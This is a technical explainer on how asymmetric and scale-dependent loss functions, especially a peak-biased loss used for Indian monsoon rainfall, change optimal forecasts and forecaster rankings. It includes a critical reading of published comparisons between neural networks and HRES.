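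| Inches | 0 mm | **0.44** | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The weather and the forecasts are the same in every row, and only the unit changes. The highest of the three forecasts scores best in millimetres, the mean scores best in centimetres, and the dry forecast scores best in inches. Even a modest change of unit can alter the ranking, since the 9 mm forecast scores better than the 24 mm one once the unit is longer than about 1.3 mm.

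MAE, MSE, the pinball loss and the expectile loss are homogeneous, so the amount of rain in their optimal forecasts doesn't depend on the unit. Bellini and colleagues prove a near-converse. When the penalties for over- and under-forecasting both start flat and curve upwards, the optimal forecast scales with the data only if both penalties are the same power of the error. The theorem doesn't cover the Indian loss, because its over-forecast penalty is a straight line, but the table shows whether its optimal forecast scales with the data.

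The mismatch also affects comparisons between places, even when everyone uses millimetres. If a town has the same chances as in the example but gets twice as much rain whenever it rains, its outcomes are 0, 20 and 120 mm, and its optimal forecast is 84 mm, 3.5 times the optimum in the example. In a town with half the rain, the optimum is 5 mm. Relative to the amounts that could fall, the loss rewards higher forecasts in wet places than in dry ones, and no one has argued for this difference.

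### Normalised data

Developers usually rescale their data before training a neural network, often by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting does no harm here, since it shifts the forecast and the rain equally, but dividing changes the unit. In the three-outcome example, the standard deviation is 17.6 mm, and with rain measured in units of that size, the optimal forecast under the Indian loss is 0.8 mm.

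Another common choice is to divide rainfall by the largest amount on record, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. Errors then cannot exceed 1, and for errors below 1 the Indian loss penalises over-forecasts more heavily than under-forecasts. A developer who copied the exponents 1.5 and 1 while using this scaling would therefore get the opposite asymmetry to the one the loss's name implies.

If a developer divides rainfall by *s* millimetres, multiplying the under-forecast penalty by √*s* restores the original loss up to a constant factor. For a standard deviation of 17.6 mm, the multiplier is about 4.2. Reports of this loss should give the units used in both training and the final comparison, because the loss may reward different forecasts in different units.

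Taking logarithms or roots of the rainfall changes the optimal forecast, even under MSE. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that squared error on transformed data is consistent for the average of the transformed values, converted back to the original scale. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a common transformation is the logarithm of 1 plus the rain. In the example, with rain in millimetres, the forecast that minimises MSE on this scale is 2.1 mm instead of 9 mm, because the transformation makes the heavy outcome less extreme. The optimal forecast under a pinball loss is the same on either scale, because it is a quantile and an increasing transformation keeps the amounts in the same order.

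### Losses that weight the rain

Under Doury and colleagues' loss with local rarity weights, raising the forecast by 1 mm increases the loss by 1 if less rain falls than forecast and reduces it by 1 + *G*² if more does. Since *G* is a fraction, the reduction is between 1 and 2. At the optimum, the probability of less rain is therefore between one and two times the probability of more, so the forecast lies between the median and the two-thirds quantile.

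A ceiling of two-thirds is low for rain. For a forecaster who knows only the local climate, so that the rain on a wet day follows the curve behind *G*, the optimum on a day that is certain to be wet is the 63% quantile. If the chance of a dry day exceeds four in seven, or 57%, the optimum is 0 mm. The optimum is also 0 mm in the three-outcome example if the average wet day brings 20 mm and the amounts follow an exponential curve.

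The networks that Sagna and colleagues trained with this loss predicted too little rain. Their forecasts averaged 0.78 to 1.07 mm a day less than the 4.17 mm observed in the test seasons. One network predicted more than 1 mm about as often as the satellite record showed it, 33% of the time, but predicted more than 50 mm only 0.4% of the time, against 1.1% in the record. Sagna and colleagues attribute this to the absolute-error term, which pulls forecasts towards the median.

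The shortage of heavy falls is weak evidence for that explanation, because a network trained on MSE would also forecast too few of them. The dry bias is much better evidence. Forecasts of the true mean would have no bias in the long run, but forecasts close to the median would be too low on average because rainfall is skewed towards high values.

Losses that multiply the whole error by a weight, such as balanced MSE, have no such ceiling. Gneiting shows that weighting the outcomes is equivalent to changing their probabilities. Each probability is multiplied by its weight, the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and the optimal forecast is found from these new probabilities. If the three amounts were hourly rates, the Hong Kong weights would be 1, 10 and 30. The 10% chance of the heaviest rain would then count as 45%, and the chance of no rain would shrink from 60% to 9%. Balanced MSE would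 therefore reward a forecast of 31.8 mm, the mean under the altered probabilities. Squared error times observed rain rewards an even higher forecast, because it gives the dry outcome no weight.

The next table lists the optimal forecasts, in millimetres of rain, for the same three outcomes. The calculations use τ = 0.9 for the pinball and expectile losses and an average wet day of 20 mm for the local rarity weights.

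| Loss | Optimal forecast (mm) |
|---|---|
| MAE | 0 |
| Absolute error with local rarity weights | 0 |
| MSE | 9 |
| Indian peak-biased loss | 24 |
| Expectile loss | 31.7 |
| Balanced MSE | 31.8 |
| Squared error times observed rain | 43.3 |
| Pinball loss | anything from 10 to 60 |

The last entry arises only because the chance of 10 mm or less in this example is exactly 0.9, which makes every figure between 10 and 60 mm a 90% quantile. The optimum would be 10 mm if τ were slightly below 0.9 and 60 mm if it were slightly above.

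### Deliberate bias in economics

Economists worked out much of this decades before anyone applied it to monsoon rain. In a 1969 paper, reprinted as Granger (2001), *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, Clive Granger pointed out that the costs of errors in business are often neither quadratic nor symmetric. He suggested adding a constant bias to the best ordinary forecast, a method he called useful but suboptimal. He also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the right bias is zero if the costs are symmetric.

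Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, applied the idea to house valuations. They asked an estate agent what errors of various sizes would cost, and fitted straight lines to the answers. Each dollar of overvaluation cost about $1.47, and each dollar of undervaluation about $0.99. At those costs, the optimal valuation is the 40% quantile of the likely selling price, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean if the errors follow a bell curve. The agent therefore had reason to value houses slightly low, whereas a flood forecaster has reason to forecast high.

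A constant bias is optimal only if every forecast is equally uncertain. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, found that when uncertainty varies between forecasts, the optimal bias varies with it. Under a pinball loss with τ = 0.9 and a normal distribution, the optimal forecast is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, which is 6.4 mm above it when the standard deviation is 5 mm and 25.6 mm when it is 20 mm. They also showed that a constant bias can be worse than none when uncertainty is very low, both for losses with unequal slopes and for one that is roughly exponential on one side.

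Under the Indian loss the bias grows faster still. For a bell-shaped distribution, solving the condition above gives an optimal forecast about half a standard deviation above the mean when the standard deviation is 4 mm, and a full standard deviation above the mean when the standard deviation is 29 mm. Rainfall is not bell-shaped, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that adding the same few millimetres to every forecast, or multiplying every forecast by the same factor, cannot make ordinary forecasts optimal for this loss.

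A forecaster could avoid choosing a single figure by supplying the whole distribution, from which each user could work out the figure that suits their own loss function. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded that forecasters generally need to do this, because forecasts of the mean are optimal only in a very limited class of situations. But comparing distributions also requires a loss, and the usual ones treat opposite errors unequally. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that CRPS penalizes a distribution with double the true spread more than one with half.

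## Why can two losses rank the same forecasters in opposite order?

Suppose 60 mm of rain falls on one day out of ten and none on the other nine. A smooth forecaster predicts the average, 6 mm, every day. A sharp forecaster predicts 50 mm on the wet day and on two of the dry days, and 0 mm on the rest. A dry forecaster predicts 0 mm every day. The table compares all three, with the best score in each row in bold.

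| Average loss over ten days | Smooth | Sharp | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 10.8 | 11.0 | **6.0** |
| MSE | **324** | 510 | 360 |
| Indian peak-biased loss | 45.1 | **13.2** | 46.5 |

Each loss ranks a different forecaster first. The smooth forecaster has a slightly lower MAE than the sharp one and a clearly lower MSE, but its Indian loss is more than three times as high.

Splitting the totals by day helps explain this. On the wet day, the sharp forecaster is off by 10 mm and the smooth one by 54 mm. On the dry days, the sharp forecaster has two errors of 50 mm, and the smooth one has nine errors of 6 mm.

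| | Sharp forecaster's saving on the wet day | Its extra loss on the nine dry days |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 44 | 46 |
| MSE | 2,816 | 4,676 |
| Indian peak-biased loss | 365 | 46 |

All three losses favour the sharp forecaster on the wet day and the smooth one on the dry days. They differ in how many false alarms the sharp forecaster can make and still win by forecasting one storm well. Under MSE or MAE, it would win with one false alarm but loses with two. Under the Indian loss, it would win even with eight, forecasting 50 mm on nine days out of ten and scoring 43.2. It would lose only with a ninth false alarm, which means forecasting 50 mm every day.

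The Indian loss penalizes timing errors more heavily. If the sharp forecaster predicts 50 mm on a single dry day and nothing on the wet day, its MSE is 610, its MAE 11.0 and its Indian loss 51.5. Both the smooth and the dry forecasters then beat it under all three losses, so some of the double penalty remains.

### What the losses disagree about

The two losses disagree partly because different reported values minimize them. The smooth forecaster reports the mean, which minimizes expected MSE. Under the Indian loss, the optimal value is 24 mm, but switching to it would only lower the forecaster's score from 45.1 to 43.2.

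The mismatch hurts the sharp forecaster's score much more. On the three days when it forecasts 50 mm, rain averages 20 mm. Forecasting 20 mm on those days would have cut its MSE from 510 to 240, well below the smooth forecaster's 324. So it loses on MSE because its 50 mm forecasts are too high, even though its forecasts contain more information than the smooth forecaster's. Under the Indian loss, the best figure for those three days is 58 mm, which is close to 50 mm. If both forecasters tailored their figures to each loss, the sharp one would win under MSE and under the Indian loss (11.9 against 43.2). They would tie under MAE, because both would forecast 0 mm every day.

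Losses also differ in how much weight they give to each event. Counting the wet day 1.7 times as much as a dry one is enough to put the sharp forecaster ahead, even if the score is still a squared error that penalizes overforecasts and underforecasts equally. The Hong Kong weights go up to 30.

The extreme case is to score only the heavy events. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, about a third of whose variance was predictable. One forecaster reported the predictable part, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the extremist's MSE was about ten times as high, 6.96 against 0.67. On the largest 5% of outcomes, its MSE was lower, 1.61 against 2.12, and the ranking by MAE also reversed. The two forecasters had identical information, so the extremist scored better on the large outcomes only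 because it always forecast higher.

Finally, two losses can penalize the same kind of bias differently. Suppose one forecaster is always 8 mm too low and another is always 12 mm too high. The first has the lower MSE, 64 against 144, but the second has the lower Indian loss, 12 against 22.6. This reversal doesn't reflect a difference in skill, since anyone who noticed the pattern could correct both forecasts perfectly by adding 8 mm to the first and subtracting 12 mm from the second.

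### Scores for the same quantity can disagree too

An obvious remedy is to tell everyone to forecast the mean and to use only scores that are consistent for it. This removes the disagreement about which number to report, but it leaves infinitely many scores to choose from. As Gneiting explains, the scores consistent for the mean are essentially those of the form

*S*(*x*, *y*) = φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*y* − *x*),

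where φ is any convex (bowl-shaped) function and φ′ is its slope. Choosing φ(*t*) = *t*² gives the squared error. Another choice gives

*y* log(*y*/*x*) − *y* + *x*,

which Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, list in an equivalent form as the score that belongs to the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. On a dry day this score is simply the forecast amount. In the ten-day example it comes to 13.8 for the smooth forecaster and 10.1 for the sharp one. The ranking is the reverse of the one by MSE, although both scores are consistent for the mean. The Poisson score does have a serious drawback for rain, because a single forecast of 0 mm on a wet day makes it infinite.

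The Poisson score also penalizes under-forecasts more than over-forecasts of the same size. If 40 mm fell, the score is 1.51 for a forecast of 30 mm and 1.07 for a forecast of 50 mm. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, points out that an asymmetric loss does not always require a biased forecast, though economists generally expect it to. Squared error is the only symmetric score among those consistent for the mean.

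The Poisson score gets its asymmetry by giving more weight to small amounts. A peak-biased score of the same form, which gives increasing weight to larger amounts, still rewards forecasting the mean, but it penalizes an over-forecast more than an equal under-forecast. With φ(*t*) = *t*³, for instance, if 40 mm fell, a forecast of 50 mm gets a 40% larger penalty than a forecast of 30 mm. The sharp forecaster does even worse under that score than under MSE, because its false alarms are forecasts of large amounts.

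Patton gives three conditions under which all scores consistent for the mean agree in the long run: one forecaster has all the information that the other has and more, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these fails, the ranking may depend on the score. Patton demonstrates each failure with artificial data:

- Wrong models: persistence beats the average of the last two values under MSE, but loses under scores that differ enough from MSE.
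- Estimation error: a correct model with five past values, fitted to only 36 observations, beats a simpler one with two past values under MSE. Under more lopsided scores the simpler model wins.
- Different information: one forecaster sees a regular signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1. The other sees a rare "crisis" signal, which arrives 5% of the time and lowers the outcome by 5.

In the last case both forecasters make perfect use of what they know. The crisis forecaster has a slightly lower MSE, 2.00 against 2.19, and also does better under scores that stress low outcomes. The other forecaster does better under scores that stress high outcomes. For rain, the rare events would be high outcomes instead of low ones, with one model that foresees rare cloudbursts and another that is good at everyday showers. Neither model is better in general, but a score has to rank one above the other.

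Patton found the same sensitivity in real forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. Professional forecasters narrowly beat a survey of consumers on squared error, but the consumer survey did better under scores that put more weight on high inflation. The ranking did not always depend on the score, since one individual professional beat another under every score Patton tried.

### The Murphy diagram

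*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that every score consistent for the mean is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ, so there is no need to try the infinitely many consistent scores one by one. The elementary score is |*y* − θ| if θ lies between the forecast and the observed amount *y*, and zero otherwise.

Ehm and colleagues interpret it as an investor's regret, but it can also describe the regret of a town with flood pumps. Suppose flood damage is proportional to rainfall, and pumping prevents all the damage but costs as much as the damage from θ mm of rain. The town pumps whenever the forecast exceeds θ. Its regret is how much more it loses than it would have if it had known the rainfall in advance. If the town doesn't pump and the rainfall *y* is above θ, its regret is *y* − θ. If it pumps and *y* is below θ, its regret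 is θ − *y*. The table gives the average regret per day in the ten-day example.

| Cost of pumping, θ (mm) | Regret with the smooth forecast | Regret with the sharp forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A Murphy diagram plots these regrets as one curve per forecaster, with θ along the horizontal axis. Here the sharp forecaster's curve is lower up to 20 mm, and the smooth forecaster's is lower between 20 and 50 mm. Beyond 50 mm the curves coincide because neither forecast triggers the pumps. The curves cross at 20 mm because that is the average rainfall on the days when the sharp forecaster warns of 50 mm. Acting on those warnings is worthwhile if pumping costs less than that average.

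MSE gives all thresholds equal weight, and the area under each curve is half the forecaster's MSE (162 for the smooth forecaster and 255 for the sharp one). The Poisson score weights each threshold by 1/θ, which puts more weight on the region where the sharp forecaster is better. Because the curves cross, each forecaster does better under some scores. If one forecaster's curve were nowhere above the other's, that forecaster would do at least as well under every score consistent for the mean, and statisticians would say that it dominates the other.

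Checking for dominance in a finite record only requires comparing the curves at the forecast values and just below them. Just below 6 mm, the regret is 5.4 for the smooth forecast and 1.2 for the sharp one. Just below 50 mm, it is 1.0 for the smooth forecast and 10 for the sharp one, so neither forecast dominates the other.

Dominance can be rare. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten artificial forecasters who had each given probabilities for 21 events, and found dominance in only three of the 45 pairs. The diagram for the mean also doesn't cover MAE or the Indian loss, because their optimal forecasts are other quantities. Ehm and colleagues provide a version for quantiles, and note that their results extend to generalized quantiles, which include the Indian loss's optimal forecast. So even people who agreed on the quantity that the Indian loss rewards would still have to choose a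 score.

Researchers disagree about how to handle this. Gneiting would accept telling forecasters only which quantity to predict, but Patton wants them to know the exact loss. Ehm and colleagues agree with Patton on competitions and paid forecasts, but point out that national weather centres serve many users whose costs are unknown. Both views seem right for their own cases. A dam operator who knows what errors cost can use a single loss, whereas a weather service would do better to publish the whole diagram.

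### When the ranking is beyond dispute

Better information guarantees a robust ranking if forecasters use it perfectly. In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved that if two forecasters make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, the better-informed one has the lower expected score. This holds for forecasts of means, quantiles and whole distributions.

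*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates the result with a simulation of three ideal forecasters with increasing information. Their average CRPS values were 1.37, 0.95 and 0.50. CRPS is a proper score, the equivalent of a consistent score for whole distributions, and a second proper score ranked the forecasters in the same order. A score that was not proper ranked a pessimist first, although the pessimist had the same information as the best forecaster and misreported it.

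Krüger and Ziegel showed that one forecaster can dominate another without knowing everything the other knows. For example, if an outcome is the sum of four independent and similar parts, someone who knows two of them dominates someone who knows only one of the other two. The result requires that both forecasts can be taken at face value, so that rain averages 20 mm on the days when the forecast is 20 mm. One forecaster then dominates if its forecasts are more spread out, meaning that they have the higher average under every convex function. A larger variance alone is not always enough.

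In the ten-day example, only the smooth forecast meets the face-value condition. The sharp forecaster could meet it by forecasting 20 mm instead of 50 mm, which requires no new information about the weather. The sharp forecast's curve in the Murphy diagram would then be lower than the smooth one's up to 20 mm and equal to it from there on. The sharp forecast would therefore dominate, and no score for the mean would rank the smooth forecast higher.

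All scores consistent for the mean also agree on the order of two imperfect forecasts if both are on the same side of the true mean. The closer forecast has the lower expected score. For example, if the true mean is 9 mm, a forecast of 12 mm beats one of 24 mm. Forecasts of 6 and 12 mm are on opposite sides of that mean and tie on MSE, but other consistent scores can favour either.

Jin, Corradi and Swanson (2016), in *Robust Forecast Comparison*, compare entire distributions of forecast errors to look for rankings that hold across a wider range of losses. One of their criteria, convex-loss superiority, covers losses that grow at least in proportion to the error. Neither of the original ten-day forecasters can be superior in this sense, because any such loss penalizes the sharp one less for under-forecasts and more for over-forecasts, and the ranking depends on how heavily the loss weights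 each.

All these guarantees concern expected scores. Over a short record, even a forecaster who dominates can lose by chance.

### How much depends on a few wet days

In the ten-day example, the wet day accounts for 88% of the smooth forecaster's Indian loss and 90% of its squared error, so both losses depend heavily on that day. Without it, the smooth forecaster would win on the Indian loss, 6.0 against 11.1. If each day independently had a 10% chance of a storm, about a third of all ten-day periods would have none. In those periods, the sharp forecaster could raise false alarms but would have no storm to forecast correctly.

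The usual check on whether a difference could be due to chance is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each day, subtract one forecaster's loss from the other's to get *d*. The test statistic is

√*n* × (average of *d*) / *s*,

where *n* is the number of days and *s* is an estimate of the standard deviation of *d*, adjusted for any tendency of similar days to follow one another. If the two forecasters are equally good in the long run and the record is long enough, the statistic lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

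Without that adjustment, the statistic for the ten days is 0.85 in favour of the sharp forecaster under the Indian loss and 0.40 in favour of the smooth one under MSE. Neither is close to significant, and ten days is too few for the test anyway. If the same pattern of days kept repeating, the difference would become significant after about 50 days under the Indian loss and about 220 under MSE. Patton's inflation record had 136 quarters, and no difference was significant under any of the scores, so the reversals there may be partly noise. Ehm and colleagues add 95% bands from this test to their Murphy diagrams to show the thresholds at which a difference is distinguishable from zero.

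The test is less reliable for heavy rain because its reliability depends on the number of heavy events. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves this for forecasts of extreme quantiles and intervals. Take two forecasts of the 90% quantile, 20 mm and 40 mm, and score them with the pinball loss. On any day with less than 20 mm of rain, the lower forecast's loss is smaller by exactly 2. On a day with more than 40 mm, its loss is larger by 18. During a dry spell the difference is constant, so *s* is zero and the test favours the lower forecast with complete confidence, whichever forecast is really better. The Indian loss also penalises over-forecasts by a fixed amount per millimetre, so the same thing can happen there.

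Coelho found signs of this in forecasts of stock market losses, using 250-day windows that should each contain about six extreme days. The remaining days contradicted the test 18.4% of the time when it significantly favoured the less cautious model, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious one. A version of the test that resamples the data largely avoided the problem in simulations.

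Very large errors cause a different failure. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, show that if extreme values are so common that the variance of *d* is infinite, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time can do so up to 70% of the time, and a longer record does not help. Squaring the errors makes an infinite variance more likely. If the probability of an error larger than *e* falls off like *e* to the power −κ, the squared error has a finite variance only when κ is above 4. The threshold is 3 for the Indian loss and 2 for MAE. Frederiksen and colleagues had exchange rates in mind, and extreme values are probably less common in daily rain, but squared error is the most vulnerable of the three losses and MAE the least, whatever the data.

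Even a reliable significance test only compares forecasters under a loss that has already been chosen. After 300 days of the repeating ten-day pattern, the smooth forecaster would be significantly better on MSE and the sharp one significantly better on the Indian loss. More data would only strengthen both results. Someone could therefore pick the loss that favours their preferred model, which is why Fissler and Ziegel (2017), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, insist on choosing the score before looking at the data.

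## What happened when a peak-biased loss was used to train and judge rainfall models?

The ranking reversals so far come from invented days, simulations and inflation data. The study that introduced the Indian peak-biased loss applied it to real monsoon forecasts, first alone and later alongside MSE.

### Persistence against a physics-based model

For the first version, in 2024, Narula and colleagues divided India into 357 grid cells, each one degree (about 111 km) across. They trained a network with the Indian loss, using only past rainfall from the monsoon months (June to September) of 1901 to 2011. They then compared it with persistence and with the physics-based model of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) over the 2021 and 2022 monsoons. Two other forecasters used small networks. One corrected the NCEP forecast using neighbouring cells, and the other combined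 it with the rainfall network.

Besides the loss, they counted how often each forecaster caught a heavy day, meaning it forecast more than 10 mm when more than 30 mm fell. A forecast of more than 30 mm was false if less than 10 mm fell.

| One-day forecast | Indian loss | Heavy days caught | Heavy forecasts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall network | 17.81 | 77% | 34% |
| Network and NCEP combined | 18.85 | 79% | 42% |
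| NCEP, corrected | 22.16 | 73% | 51% |
| Persistence | 23.05 | 57% | 44% |
| NCEP | 23.98 | 81% | 66% |

NCEP detected the most heavy days but had the worst peak-biased loss, behind persistence, which detected the fewest. NCEP came last even though Narula and colleagues had helped it by using, for each Indian cell, whichever of five nearby NCEP cells had the lowest error.

Their counts for 20 large cities suggest why. NCEP forecast at least 30 mm on 1,438 occasions, but that much rain fell only 332 times. On 917 of those 1,438 occasions the city got 10 mm or less, so each of these false alarms added at least 20 to the total loss. Averaged over 20 cities and 244 days, they account for at least 3.8 of NCEP's average loss of 32.4 in the cities. That is more than the 3.6 gap between NCEP and persistence, which averaged 28.9. The Indian loss penalizes each false alarm lightly, but NCEP produced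 so many that the total was large.

The measure of heavy days caught is also very lenient. A 150 mm cloudburst counts as caught if the forecast was 11 mm, even though the Indian loss for that forecast is about 1,640.

At three days the conflict disappears, because persistence caught more of the heavy totals than NCEP (60% against 52%) and again had the lower loss (120 against 131). The rainfall network caught 95%, partly because it forecast heavy rain very often. In the 20 cities it forecast three-day totals of at least 60 mm 1,385 times, but such totals occurred 512 times, a frequency bias of 2.7. For one-day falls of at least 30 mm its frequency bias was 1.5. Training on this loss should push a network's forecasts upward, and more so over three days.

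### Ten forecasters under two losses

In the 2025 version, Narula and colleagues reduced the cells to a quarter of a degree, giving 12,422 cells, and replaced NCEP with HRES. They also trained a second network that used recent humidity, cloud cover, wind and other weather data in addition to rainfall. In "HRES+", a small network corrects the HRES forecast for each cell using that cell and its four neighbours. The ensemble combines HRES with the weather-data network.

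The simpler baselines are persistence, climatology, two linear regressions and the average of the last 20 days. One regression predicts tomorrow's rain from today's, and the other uses the last five days in the cell and its neighbours. The table gives both losses, with each forecaster's rank in brackets.

| Forecaster | Indian loss, 1 day | MSE, 1 day | Indian loss, 3 days | MSE, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
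| Weather-data network | 18.24 (1) | 269 (1) | 67.28 (1) | 2,879 (1) |
| Ensemble | 18.96 (2) | 294 (2) | 74.73 (2) | 3,020 (2) |
| Rainfall network | 20.90 (3) | 312 (3) | 81.87 (3) | 3,752 (3) |
| HRES+ | 22.13 (4) | 344 (4) | 84.15 (5) | 3,884 (4) |
| HRES | 22.25 (5) | 357 (5) | 85.59 (6) | 4,486 (5) |
| Persistence | 25.42 (6) | 448 (8) | 114.06 (8) | 8,300 (8) |
| Climatology | 27.10 (7) | 510 (9) | 120.50 (9) | 8,963 (9) |
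| Five-day regression | 27.22 (8) | 364 (6) | 83.45 (4) | 4,707 (6) |
| One-day regression | 28.58 (9) | 398 (7) | 106.42 (7) | 5,386 (7) |
| 20-day average | 29.75 (10) | 563 (10) | 126.75 (10) | 9,445 (10) |

Narula and colleagues conclude that the two losses agree, because "lower MSE corresponds to lower *L*", where *L* is the peak-biased loss. That holds for 84 of the 90 possible pairs, including every pair among the top three. The six exceptions all involve the regressions. At one day, persistence and climatology move ahead of both regressions when ranked by the Indian loss instead of MSE. At three days, the five-day regression ranks ahead of HRES and HRES+ on the Indian loss but behind both on MSE.

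Persistence may rank better because its forecasts vary as much as the rain itself. It therefore sometimes predicts a large amount on a day when a large amount falls, and the Indian loss discounts most of the error when the predicted heavy rain doesn't fall. A regression, if fitted by least squares in the usual way, stays closer to the average and falls far short on heavy days.

Climatology is smoother than either regression, so this explanation does not apply to it. Its scores are also odd. By the formula for squared error in the first section, a forecast that varies as much as the weather can beat the long-term average only if its correlation with the outcome is above 0.5. Narula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.49 for persistence in 2022 and 2023, and that figure is raised by lasting differences between wet and dry places, which climatology captures too. Persistence should therefore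 have a higher MSE than climatology, but in the table climatology's MSE is 14% higher. The table may cover different years, but until someone explains the discrepancy, climatology's overtaking of the regressions deserves little weight.

The reversal at three days is narrow. The five-day regression's Indian loss is 2.5% lower than that of HRES, but its MSE is 4.9% higher. HRES may forecast too little rain over three days, as NCEP did in the 2024 version, and the Indian loss would penalize that. Narula and colleagues give no bias for any forecaster, so this is a guess. They also give no margins of error and do not state whether all ten rows cover the same years. The networks and persistence have forecasts for 2012 to 2023, but HRES+ and the ensemble have them only for 2021 to 2023.

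### How far behind is HRES?

HRES has a higher error than the weather-data network under both losses and at both lead times, and under the Indian loss its error is also higher in each of the 20 cities. The gap is larger under MSE. At one day, HRES's error is 22% higher than the network's under the Indian loss and 33% higher under MSE. At three days, the figures are 27% and 56%.

Most of the gap between these percentages arises because the two losses scale differently with error, so the percentages can't be compared directly. If every error grows by 10%, MSE grows by 21%, and the Indian loss by between 10% and 15%. RMSE, the square root of MSE, is in millimetres, and HRES's is 15% higher than the network's at one day and 25% higher at three. If HRES's errors were simply the network's errors enlarged by those amounts, its Indian loss would be 15 to 24% higher at one day and 25 to 39% higher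 at three. The actual figures, 22% and 27%, fall within those ranges.

Jain and colleagues lead with the 22% and 27% figures, and call their results the first evidence that a machine learning model can outperform HRES in short-term monsoon forecasts. But the tables in both 2025 versions have a column headed "% Higher Error" that mixes the losses. Recalculating it for one-day forecasts gives the following.

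| Forecaster | Excess Indian loss (%) | Excess MSE (%) | Published column (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 3.9 | 9.6 | 9.56 |
| Rainfall network | 14.6 | 16.2 | 16.21 |
| HRES+ | 21.3 | 28.1 | 28.21 |
| HRES | 22.0 | 32.9 | 32.90 |
| Persistence | 39.4 | 66.8 | 39.36 |
| Climatology | 48.6 | 89.9 | 59.02 |
| Five-day regression | 49.2 | 35.6 | 30.98 |
| One-day regression | 56.7 | 48.1 | 32.18 |
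| 20-day average | 63.1 | 109.7 | 81.68 |

The first four published figures match MSE, the one for persistence matches the Indian loss, and the last four match neither. This mixture hides the reversal in ranking. Persistence leads both regressions under the Indian loss but trails them in the published column, 39% against 31% and 32%. At three days, the whole column matches MSE.

### Counts that do not fit together

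Narula and colleagues also counted hits, misses and false alarms for the weather-data network and HRES in 2022 and 2023. At a threshold of 26 mm, the network had a detection rate of 0.785, against 0.716 for HRES, and a false alarm ratio of 0.184, against 0.243. It also did better at the other three thresholds. If these results are sound, they would be the best evidence that the network's low loss reflects better forecasts of heavy rain.

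The counts have serious problems. The main text gives the network 8,400 hits above 26 mm, but the appendix gives the same network, with the same loss, 3,728. Even the number of days on which that much rain fell changes from 10,700 to 4,546, though it doesn't depend on the forecast. The totals in both places are close to the number of cells times the days of one monsoon season, not two. In the appendix, the count of wet cell-days is 10% of one season's total, and the counts above 3.5, 14 and 26 mm are 18%, 6% and 3% of the wet cell-days, all matching to the nearest whole number. Such round shares are very unlikely in counts of real rain, but would be expected if the counts were calculated from rounded percentages.

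The counts don't fit the table of losses either. The error of a persistence forecast is the difference between two days' rain, so its square cannot exceed the sum of the two days' squared rainfall. An MSE of 448 therefore means that squared rainfall averages at least 224 mm². If only 0.7% of days exceed 26 mm, as the main text reports, the root-mean-square rainfall on those days would have to be almost 180 mm. With the appendix's figure of 0.3%, it would have to be about 270 mm, well into India's "extremely heavy" class. The losses and the counts cover different years, but that can't plausibly explain such a large discrepancy.

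The appendix justifies the exponent of 1.5 with the same kind of counts. These are the figures for 26 mm, where 4,546 events occurred.

| Exponent for under-forecasts | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Forecasts of heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,106 | 1,440 | 1,254 | 4,360 |
| 1.25 | 3,384 | 1,162 | 1,097 | 4,481 |
| 1.5 | 3,728 | 818 | 818 | 4,546 |
| 1.75 | 3,525 | 1,021 | 936 | 4,461 |

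As the exponent increases to 1.5, hits rise and false alarms fall, but beyond that both get worse. This differs from what a forecaster with fixed knowledge should do, which is to produce more hits and more false alarms, because a higher exponent rewards higher forecasts. The number of heavy forecasts barely changes. Even with an exponent of 1, when the loss is plain MAE and rewards the median, the network forecasts heavy rain 96% as often as it occurs. At 1.75 it forecasts heavy rain slightly less often than at 1.5, whereas in 2024 the group had found that higher exponents made their networks overshoot.

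Something other than the shift in the optimal forecast would have to be the cause, such as the loss happening to make the network learn better. That is possible, and other experiments give it some support. But with an exponent of 1.5, misses and false alarms are exactly equal at all four thresholds, so the network's frequency bias is exactly 1. That is strange for a network whose loss favors high forecasts and whose 2024 predecessor made far too many of them. These counts are therefore weak evidence for the exponent and about HRES. The comparison of the ten forecasters relies on the table of losses instead.

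### The advantage of being scored on one's training loss

The Indian loss was used both to train the networks and to judge them. Nobody adjusted HRES towards the high forecasts that this loss rewards, which could explain part of its 22% deficit.

The networks were not trained on MSE, yet the weather-data network's MSE is still a quarter below that of HRES at one day and 36% below at three, so its lead is not limited to the loss it was trained on. But MSE also favours trained models, because HRES incurs the full double penalty and a trained model that hedges avoids much of it. Both the training loss and MSE therefore favour a trained model over a raw physics-based one, for different reasons.

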